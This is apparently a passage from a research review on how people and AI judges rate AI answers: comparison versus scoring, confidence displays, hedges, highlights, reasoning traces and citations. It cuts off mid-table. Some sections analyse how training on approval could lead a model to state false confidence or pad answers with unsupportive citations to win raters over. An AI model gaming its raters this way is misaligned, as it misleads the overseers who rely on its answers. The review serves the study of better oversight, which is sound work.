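Comparison has also produced higher agreement in tasks less like fact-checking, but higher agreement doesn't mean that raters are fooled less. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, and their rankings agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them (0.80 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the eight raters were faster and agreed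 more when they compared image captions than when they scored them.

### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct preference in 59.4% of pairs. Most of these mismatches were a tie in one format and a preference in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs.

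Part of the mismatch between scores and comparisons is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement by checking one person's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. With the same half credit, agreement between scores and comparisons is about 63%. Majority verdicts should be steadier than one person's, so the formats probably do differ somewhat, but the headline figure overstates the difference.

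The study also does little to show which format makes raters care more about accuracy. According to its abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accurate answers when comparing. In the example the paper discusses, however, people preferred the denser answer when comparing and marked it down when scoring.

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new requests. People then judged the chosen answers against those of a reference model. When people compared the answers side by side, the comparison-trained reward model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people scored each answer on its own, the two were nearly level, with the score-trained model slightly ahead. A team that trains and tests with the same format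 could therefore see an improvement that would barely show up if it tested with the other.

Findeis and colleagues created gold labels by planting errors, though only for comparison. They took 100 pairs of answers from one model, changed one to three names, numbers, dates or similar facts in one answer of each pair, and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other. Three people without special expertise then said which answer they preferred. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they chose one, they chose the more accurate answer 76.8% of the time.

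Over all the pairs, that comes to about 63% correct choices, 19% wrong ones and 18% ties. Every pair contained a planted error, so each tie was also a failure to catch the error or give it enough weight. Raters therefore failed to favor the more accurate answer in more than a third of cases, even with both answers on the same screen. If they had been forced to choose and had guessed on the ties, about 28% of their choices would have been wrong. Nobody scored these answers one at a time, so there is no way to know whether raters would have done better or worse that way.

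### AI judges and polished wrong answers

Researchers have separated style from quality more cleanly in tests of AI judges. These experiments provide direct evidence only about models, but they do test the prediction that comparing answers magnifies the effect of style.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers each of four AI judges preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The rewrite reversed about 35% of preferences when the judges compared the answers directly and about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

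Scores may look robust partly because the scale is coarse. On another set of questions, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave identical scores in 85–93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Suppose a judge's impressions of two answers are 5.1 and 4.8, and an assertive rewrite raises the second to 5.2. In a direct comparison, the judge now prefers the rewritten answer. If it scores in whole numbers, though, it gives both answers a 5 before and after the rewrite, even though it is just as biased as in the comparison.

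Rounding doesn't remove such a bias from a large set of ratings. If impressions are spread evenly along the scale, a boost of 0.4 moves 40% of answers up by a whole point, so the average score still rises by 0.4. A reward model trained on the scores could still learn to favor the assertive style. Rounding might also hide less of the bias when the raters are human. Human raters in Bansal and colleagues' study gave tied scores to 41% of the pairs, although those pairs weren't matched for quality.

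It isn't clear how much rounding contributed to the 9%. Tripathi and colleagues describe averaging over the probabilities that a judge assigns to each score, which should make exact ties rare, yet they report many. The judges may also have liked text that a newer model had rewritten, whatever the style, which could explain why the three styles reversed almost identical shares of direct comparisons (34.9%, 35.2% and 35.5%).

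However, a coarse scale can't explain everything. In another test, each request included three formatting instructions, such as a number of paragraphs or words to include, and a program checked whether the answers followed them. When Tripathi and colleagues added assertive wording to answers that broke one or two instructions, the judges' accuracy fell sharply in direct comparisons but barely changed with scores. A tie would not have counted as correct, because the better answer had to rank higher.

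*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with finer scores. Their adversarial test had 319 pairs in which one answer followed the request and the other looked good but didn't. For this test, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so scores could fall between whole numbers. They also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. The table shows how often a judge matched the human label.

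| AI judge | Adversarial pairs, scoring | Adversarial pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Judges did better scoring answers one at a time on adversarial pairs, where the worse answer was deceptively attractive, and better comparing two answers on ordinary pairs. The result on ordinary pairs may overstate the advantage of comparison, because the judges scored those answers in whole numbers, which produces unwanted ties. On adversarial pairs, scoring beat comparison by 16 percentage points for the weakest judge but only 2 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The gap may be smaller still for current models.

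The weaker judges sometimes saw the flaw in an answer and chose it anyway. Jeong and colleagues had judges list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 of the cases that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. In one case, the request was for a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence. The judge noted that "Spinach It To Win" might be exaggerated or sensational but still preferred it.

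Jeong and colleagues then had the judges assess each answer separately before comparing the two. Accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o. Accuracy on the ordinary pairs changed little, ranging from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 3.1. A rating interface for people could copy this order by asking for a verdict on one answer before showing the other. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complicated choices by considering only limited information. This gives some reason to expect that people would benefit too, but confirming it would require a test with human raters.

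### What the response form lets raters express

Some wrong approvals have nothing to do with what raters notice. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong, and that whether one answer in a pair is wrong doesn't depend on the other. Then 36% of pairs contain two correct answers, 48% contain one of each, and 16% contain two wrong ones. In that last group, a rater who has to pick A or B endorses a wrong answer however carefully they check. With $w$ as the share of answers that are wrong and $e$ as the pairwise error rate,

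$$\text{share of winning answers that are wrong} = w^2 + 2w(1-w)e$$

If $e$ is 23%, roughly the rate for the planted-error pairs excluding ties, then 16% + 11% = 27% of the winners are wrong, and better checking can reduce only the 11%.

The independence assumption is optimistic, because a model that gets a hard question wrong once will often get it wrong again. Suppose the model is wrong 70% of the time on half of its questions and 10% of the time on the rest. The overall share of wrong answers is still 40%, but both answers are wrong in 25% of pairs.

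In pairs like these, raters can still reasonably prefer the answer with the less serious mistake. But if they don't notice either mistake, they choose based on helpfulness, clarity or style. A reward model trained on such choices will also reward those traits in pairs where only one answer is correct.

Other response forms give raters a way out. The table shows what a careful rater could record in each case.

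| Response form | Two correct answers | Two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | One answer wins | One answer wins |
| Choice with a tie option | Tie | Tie |
| Choice with "tie" and "both bad" | Tie | Both bad |
| Choice plus a verdict on whether each answer is correct | Both correct, and one may win | Both wrong, and one may win |

A tie option keeps raters from having to choose arbitrarily between answers that seem equally good. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), ranking was more reliable than scoring for judging coherence but less reliable for judging repetition. Most of the summaries had no repetition, so raters who had to rank them without ties may have been choosing more or less at random. Translators also used ties more when they could see that two translations were equally good. For Chinese to English, 7% of pairs tied when translators marked errors in one translation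 at a time, compared with 17% when they worked on both side by side.

But a "tie" can mean that both answers are right, that both are wrong, or that the rater couldn't tell. Researchers also tend to leave ties out of training. Bansal and colleagues removed the pairs that their judge had called equal before training the comparison-based reward model, because the usual formula needs a winner. Some versions of the Bradley–Terry formula include ties, and Zhao and colleagues used one for their paintings. But even these versions treat a tie only as evidence that two items are equally good, which doesn't show whether they are good enough.

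A "both bad" button lets raters record that both answers are wrong, but the model learns from this only if the developer uses it, for example by giving both answers a low score. Otherwise the two answers drop out of the training data, which is still better than rewarding one of them.

In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out that when people are choosing the best items from a large pool, comparing the two worst reveals little about which items belong at the top. They propose using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the promising candidates, then comparing those with one another. They tested the method only in simulation. For AI answers, this would mean first asking whether each answer is correct, then comparing only those that pass.

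Asking for a separate verdict on correctness doesn't guarantee that raters will check. Hosking and colleagues asked raters specifically about factual errors, and the raters still missed most of them, especially in assertive answers. It may also matter whether raters give the verdict before or after seeing the other answer. In another test, Bansal and colleagues had people score two answers from 1 to 7 while looking at both. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by separately collected scores in 58% of pairs. Ties and ordinary disagreement probably also explain much of the difference, but scores given on a comparison screen can't safely replace scores given in isolation.

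Raters can also mark the exact passage that is wrong, as the translators did. Song and colleagues describe a variant called Error Span Annotation, in which people first highlight the errors and their severity and then give the whole passage a score. Highlighting makes the rater point to something specific before passing judgment, which a general impression of quality doesn't require. (If an AI fills in the highlights beforehand, they become an aid that can itself be wrong.)

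Asking raters to mark up answers and give reasons can add little work. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people read two long answers based on a source document, highlight what they liked and disliked, tick reasons, and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone. Raters spent most of that time reading, because both tasks required them to read two long answers carefully. On a site where people vote after a quick look, another 36 seconds could easily double the time per vote.

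These highlights recorded likes and dislikes, and nobody checked them against gold labels. People marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer but hardly ever marked the same ones. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that raters weren't asked to mark every fault, so they didn't necessarily approve of the passages they left unmarked. This is a serious limitation for factual errors, because a rater who left a false date unmarked may have checked it and got it wrong, or never looked at it.

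Human judges preferred answers from a model trained on the highlights to answers from one trained on ordinary choices, with Elo ratings of 1634 and 1465. But a language model created the training pairs by rewriting the disliked passages one at a time, so this gain doesn't show that highlighting helped anyone catch a wrong answer. To test that, researchers would have to plant errors, ask raters to highlight only factual mistakes, and count the errors they found and the correct statements they marked by accident.

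## Does showing a model's confidence help raters reject wrong answers?

Showing a model's confidence can help raters reject wrong answers if confidence is usually lower for those answers and raters can check the low-confidence ones. It can also make wrong answers harder to catch when the confidence shown is high. Most of the evidence comes from paid crowdworkers acting as ordinary users of an AI tool, and few of the experiments report how often people accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected correct ones.

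### What calibration tells a rater

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with 90% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence, and gets 90 of the first group and 60 of the second right. The model is perfectly calibrated, and 50 of its answers are wrong. The table shows how raters might react to the stated confidence.

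| | Confidence hidden | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved at 90% confidence (of 10) | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong answers approved at 60% confidence (of 40) | 16 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 32% |
| Correct answers rejected at 90% confidence (of 90) | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answers rejected at 60% confidence (of 60) | 6 | 18 |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 14% |

The false positive rate falls because most errors are among the answers labeled 60%, which raters now distrust. But raters approve twice as many of the errors labeled 90% as before. That label is accurate for the group as a whole but doesn't show which ten answers are wrong.

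Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

The model in the example has an error of 0. If its confidence were 90% for all 200 answers, the error would be 0.15, because only 75% are correct. If its confidence were 75% for every answer, the error would again be 0, but the confidence would be useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

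That ability is called discrimination. A common measure of it is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example model scores 0.70. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports typical values of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions, and calculates that a model would have to discard over half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration also remains poor, especially when models work as agents and must decide whether to act, verify or ask for help.

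Even a perfectly calibrated number needn't change a verdict. Suppose approving a wrong answer does $k$ times as much damage as rejecting a correct one. For an answer with confidence $c$, approval has an expected cost of $k(1-c)$ and rejection a cost of $c$. A rater who knows nothing else should therefore approve when

$$c > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If approving a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold is 50%, and the rater should approve all 200 answers in the example. If a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 80%, and the rater should reject every answer with 60% confidence, including the 60 that are correct. A rater with time to check some answers can do better by checking the doubtful ones.

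### Numerical scores

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested a calibrated confidence score on a task with known answers. Using census data, 72 crowdworkers predicted whether each of 40 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction, saw information about a statistical model's prediction, and then kept theirs or switched to the model's. Half the workers saw the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. Workers earned 5 cents for each correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

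Showing workers the model's confidence made them switch to its prediction significantly more often when that confidence was above 80%, but made little difference below that level. Final accuracy didn't improve. On their own, workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence, so workers who doubted it had only a weaker guess to use instead. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate the results by whether the model was right, so they don't report how often workers accepted wrong predictions or rejected correct ones. Workers who saw the score probably accepted more of the model's confident mistakes as well as more of its correct predictions.

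The null result may understate how much a confidence score could help raters. When there are only two possible answers, a calibrated model's choice is right at least half the time, so rejecting it helps only if the person has information the model lacks. An open-ended answer can have a 20% chance of being correct, and a rater can reject it without knowing the right one. Jain and colleagues studied a task closer to rating, adding a confidence score to an AI checker's verdict on factual sentences.

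### Verbal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could follow links and search the web.

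The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge contained no information about whether an answer was right. The table uses their statistical estimates, and accepting an answer means giving the same answer as the AI.

| Answers seen | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 56.4% | 7.8% |
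| First-person group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than they increased rejection of correct ones. People who worked without AI still did better on the questions the AI got wrong, giving the wrong answer 35.3% of the time.

A hedge added at random doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, so it can help only by changing what people do next. In the first-person group, 34.1% of people reported doing their own web search for hedged answers, compared with 23.0% for unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, people spent 2.23 minutes on hedged answers and 1.84 minutes on unhedged ones. The hedges seem to have prompted people to check the answers, so raters who can't look anything up would probably benefit much less.

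There was little sign that a missing hedge made wrong answers more convincing. The first-person group accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers than the group that never saw a hedge, and the impersonal group accepted about the same share. But the analysis was exploratory, and people had only eight questions to learn what a missing hedge might mean.

Hedges should be more useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined this with 301 crowdworkers, who each estimated the chance that a model's answer was correct for 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions. The three models' internal confidence, which people didn't see, distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUC of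 only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations mostly failed to convey which answers were doubtful.

In a second round, the explanations said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its actual confidence. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. Steyvers and colleagues then analyzed only the estimates for which the wording matched the model's confidence. Within this subset, calibration and discrimination improved. This was a simulation, since nobody used an interface whose wording consistently matched the model's confidence. Probability estimates also don't give a false positive rate.

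People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate in the matched subset. As in the income experiment, they could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. That may be enough for a rater who only has to approve or reject. The 2026 experiment described earlier, in which researchers added hedges only to an AI partner's incorrect turns, supports this.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

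A long answer may contain one false number among many correct ones, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't help a rater find it. Highlighting can help if the highlights fall on errors. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct three faulty programs written by the coding model Codex, with ten minutes for each. Each programmer corrected one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that most programmers in an earlier group had changed.

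| | No highlights | Codex's own probabilities | Earlier programmers' edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |

The differences in tests passed weren't statistically significant, but programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with those based on Codex's probabilities. A token can have a low probability because the model is unsure what is true, or because there are many good ways to write the same thing, such as several suitable names for a variable. In one example, a program meant to convert numbers to base 7 added a zero to every result. The probability-based method highlighted correct words such as "class" and "return", while the edit-based method highlighted the zero.

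That method resembles a separate checker more than the answering model's own confidence. It was an unusually good checker because it drew on people who had already repaired the same three programs. The result shows what accurate highlights could achieve, but an automatic checker applied to new answers would do worse.

Highlights could also lead people to neglect everything else. Programmers with edit-based highlights left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. Programmers without highlights left about 87% of the comparable tokens unchanged, by calculation from the published rates. Their published figure is 79.3%, but it includes the faulty tokens that the edit-based method would have highlighted. The study was a weak test of whether people miss unmarked errors, though, because these programs had few errors outside the highlights. The clearest case was a rare input that still failed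 after the extra zero was gone. Three of nine programmers with edit-based highlights overlooked it, as did two of eleven without highlights, but these are too few programmers to show a difference.

Highlights had a larger effect in an experiment reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). In three rounds, 120 crowdworkers used an AI search tool to decide which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw those in red and the rest in green. The first two comparisons were easy for the model, but in the third comparison its first response often contained a wrong measurement.

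On that third comparison, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, versus 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colors. All three groups did about equally well on the easy comparisons, so the highlights did not visibly increase wrong decisions, though they did take up more time. Among people whose first query asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question in the third round, versus 2 of 19 without. In the second round, where the first response was usually right, 5 of 24 with highlights and 2 of 19 without asked one.

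Spatharioti and colleagues arranged the task so that the model would usually have low confidence in the wrong measurement. The result therefore shows that people respond to a warning when it appears on the wrong measurement, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence would put a warning there without that arrangement. The experiment didn't test what happens when the model is confident about the wrong measurement, which the third group would then have seen in green.

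### Displayed reasoning

Many recent models write out a reasoning trace before answering. A trace can reveal uncertainty, for example when the model goes back over a step several times. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), one participant looked for errors in the places where a model repeated itself, but many participants found long traces repetitive and hard to follow.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether traces help people judge answers. They recruited high school graduates online, 25 for each of five versions of the screen. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each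 correct verdict. The rates below are calculated from the published recall and accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 39% |
| Full reasoning trace | 55% | 24% |
| Summary of the trace | 52% | 35% |
| Argument that the answer is correct | 58% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 47% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that traces make people accept more answers, whether correct or not, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this well. The full trace raised approval of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, and it gave the same overall accuracy (60.4%) as the arguments for and against.

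Showing the trace therefore seems to have reduced false rejections without helping people catch errors. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, even the 6-point drop for the two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. The summary, which resembles what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users, made little difference to either rate.

### When training can change the confidence

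The model in these experiments could not adapt to the people judging it, as it can during RLHF. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". If raters reward confident wording even half as strongly, a model can gain more approval by dropping its hedges than by correcting its mistakes. Raters also tend to overlook errors in assertive answers, which adds to the incentive to sound sure. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

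It is less clear whether this explains why existing models are overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes, but tested neither. One is RLHF, and the other is that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes whatever text best fits that answer.

In the 200-answer example, suppose training leaves the answers unchanged but leads the model to state 90% confidence for half of those it used to rate at 60%. The 90% group now contains 120 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. If raters treat the labels as before, they approve 24 of those 30 wrong answers and 4 of the 20 wrong answers still labeled 60%. The false positive rate rises to 56%, above the 40% with no confidence shown.

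A developer could notice that only 80% of the "90%" answers are right and change the label to 80%. This would restore calibration, but the AUC would still be 0.60, down from 0.70, because the model now separates its doubtful answers from the others less well. If the model stated 90% for every answer, the AUC would be 0.5, and no relabeling could recover the lost information.

Showing raters the model's internal probabilities instead of its stated confidence offers only partial protection, since RLHF changes those probabilities too. A separate checker is safer because rewarding the answering model doesn't directly change the checker's confidence scores. But if raters approve more answers when those scores are high, the answering model can still learn to write wrong answers that score highly.

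A developer can also train the stated confidence on gold labels instead of approval. The model receives a penalty of $(c-y)^2$, known as the Brier score, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%, so exaggerating increases the penalty. This method requires gold labels for at least a sample of answers, and approval must not also reward confident wording. After each round of training, the developer can use the same sample to check whether the display still works by comparing the stated confidence of correct and wrong answers and counting the errors that raters approved at high confidence.

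## Do citations make wrong answers easier to catch or easier to accept?

Citations help raters catch a wrong answer when they open the source and find that it contradicts the answer. But raters who don't open it may take the citation as a sign of careful research and trust the answer more. Most studies of citations have measured trust or preference, which are weak indicators of how often people accept wrong answers.

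### A way to check and a sign of quality

Suppose an AI answer wrongly states that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and cites a website of population statistics. Raters can catch the error by opening the site, where they can find that Brazil has only about half of the continent's people. If they don't open it, the citation may still lead them to assume that the answer is based on good data.

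If citations mainly help raters check answers, they should reduce wrong approvals only among raters who open them. But they should increase approval even when they don't lead to any source if raters mainly treat them as a sign of quality. The effect of opening a source also depends on what it contains.

| What the source contains | If the rater doesn't open it | If the rater opens it |
|---|---|---|
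| Facts that contradict the wrong answer | Approval may rise | Approval should fall |
| Nothing relevant, or the link is broken | Approval may rise | The rater sees that the answer lacks support, but not that it is wrong |
| The same mistake as the answer | Approval may rise | Approval should rise further |

The last case is a problem even for a system that cites perfectly. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that a correctly cited passage can itself be false, or misleading without more context.

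### Trust and votes when few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers shortened the answers to three sentences and added zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were web pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while for others they were random pages from earlier participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant.

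According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the figures support this only weakly. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, while random ones raised it by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. The gap between valid and random citations is also hard to interpret, because people could tell them apart only by hovering over a citation to see its web address, and they did this for just 193 of 1,976 answers. That is too few to explain most of the gap, so the two groups of people may have differed in how generously they rated. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes these differences look more certain than they are.

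*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides firmer evidence from a larger experiment. Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults the answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. One group saw the answers with links to sources, and another saw the same text without them. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect that remained significant when tested against random reshufflings of the groups.

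Within the group that saw links, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which wasn't significant. But the other links in those answers still worked, and few people seem to have checked the links. People with links clicked only about one more time per three answers than people without them, and spent six more seconds on each answer.

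Two of the nine answers contained real mistakes. One, about how governments fight inflation, included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly increased trust in this answer, although the article could have exposed the mistake. The other answer gave too narrow an age range for a booster vaccine, and links didn't significantly change trust in it. Participants rated how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed but never had to approve or reject one, so the study didn't measure a false positive rate.

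Votes show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web, using a section of the website now called Arena. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the claim it was cited for. The number of irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as well as the number of supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-unit lead on either measure gives an answer about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

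These are correlations, and answers with more citations may also cover more of the question. But if voters do reward citations whether or not they support the claims, training on those votes rewards a model almost as much for citing a loosely related page, which is easier to find, as for citing the right one.

Unsupportive citations were common in early AI search engines. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the output of four, including Bing Chat and perplexity.ai. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported. These figures are too old to describe current products, but both measures remain useful because a system could make nearly all its citations supportive by citing only its safest claims, leaving raters no sources to check for the risky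 ones.

### An experiment in which sources reduced wrong approvals

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether people accepted wrong answers. They gave 308 crowdworkers eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The responses came with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. In the table, accepting an answer means giving the same answer as Theta.

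| Shown with Theta's answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Sources reduced both kinds of error, so they didn't merely make people more suspicious. The last two rows are the fairest comparison for most chatbots, because chatbots usually explain their answers. In that comparison, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 percentage points.

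The same experiment also found signs that people treat sources as a mark of quality. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7 and their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. But they accepted fewer of these wrong answers. If the researchers had collected only the ratings, they might have concluded that sources make wrong answers more convincing.

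People opened at least one link in 22–28% of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. They accepted 63.0% of wrong answers when they had opened a link, 75.8% when they had left the links unopened, and 80.5% when there were no links. Opening links probably helped, but the people who chose to open them may have been more careful to begin with.

Unopened links did not appear to increase wrong approvals. The rate of wrong approvals was 5 points lower with unopened links than with no links, though this difference could be due to chance.

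The experiment's conditions also favored sources. Kim and colleagues took the links from the AI search engine Perplexity and found that they were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. Accurate pages often contradict a wrong answer on the same subject, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because its sources contradicted it. Random or broken links would not have helped them do this.

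### How often people open sources

Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, then checked the sources and realized that ChatGPT had the board size wrong. The participants checked sources in 30 of the 47 cases where ChatGPT provided them, far more often than people did in the online experiment. They were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more thorough.

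Evaluators can also open sources often when no one is observing them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts, with the two documents it had used available in the same window. Participants had up to five minutes per claim.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation to see its web address | 10% of answers |
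| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Opening at least one link | 22–28% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, video calls | Checking the sources | 64% of answers with sources |
| Warren and colleagues | Opening both documents for every claim | 64% of people |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, since the last one counts people and the others count answers. The tasks also differed. Ding and colleagues asked only how much people trusted an answer, whereas Warren and colleagues asked whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, which gave people a clearer reason to look at the evidence. Still, a document that opens beside the answer takes less effort to check than a website in another tab, and that may matter a good deal to raters who judge hundreds of answers.

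Explanations may reduce checking. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of people who saw no real explanation opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who saw one. Kim and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction, which wasn't quite significant. A rater who has just read a fluent explanation may feel there is little left to check.

### How both results can hold

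Let $o$ be the share of wrong answers for which raters open a source. The false positive rate is then

$$f = o \times f_{\text{opened}} + (1-o) \times f_{\text{unopened}}$$

Suppose raters approve 60% of wrong answers that have no citations. When wrong answers do have citations, raters approve 65% if they don't open the source or if they open it and find nothing useful, and 35% if they open it and find that it contradicts the answer.

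| Share of wrong answers for which raters open a source | False positive rate if every source contradicts the answer | False positive rate if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
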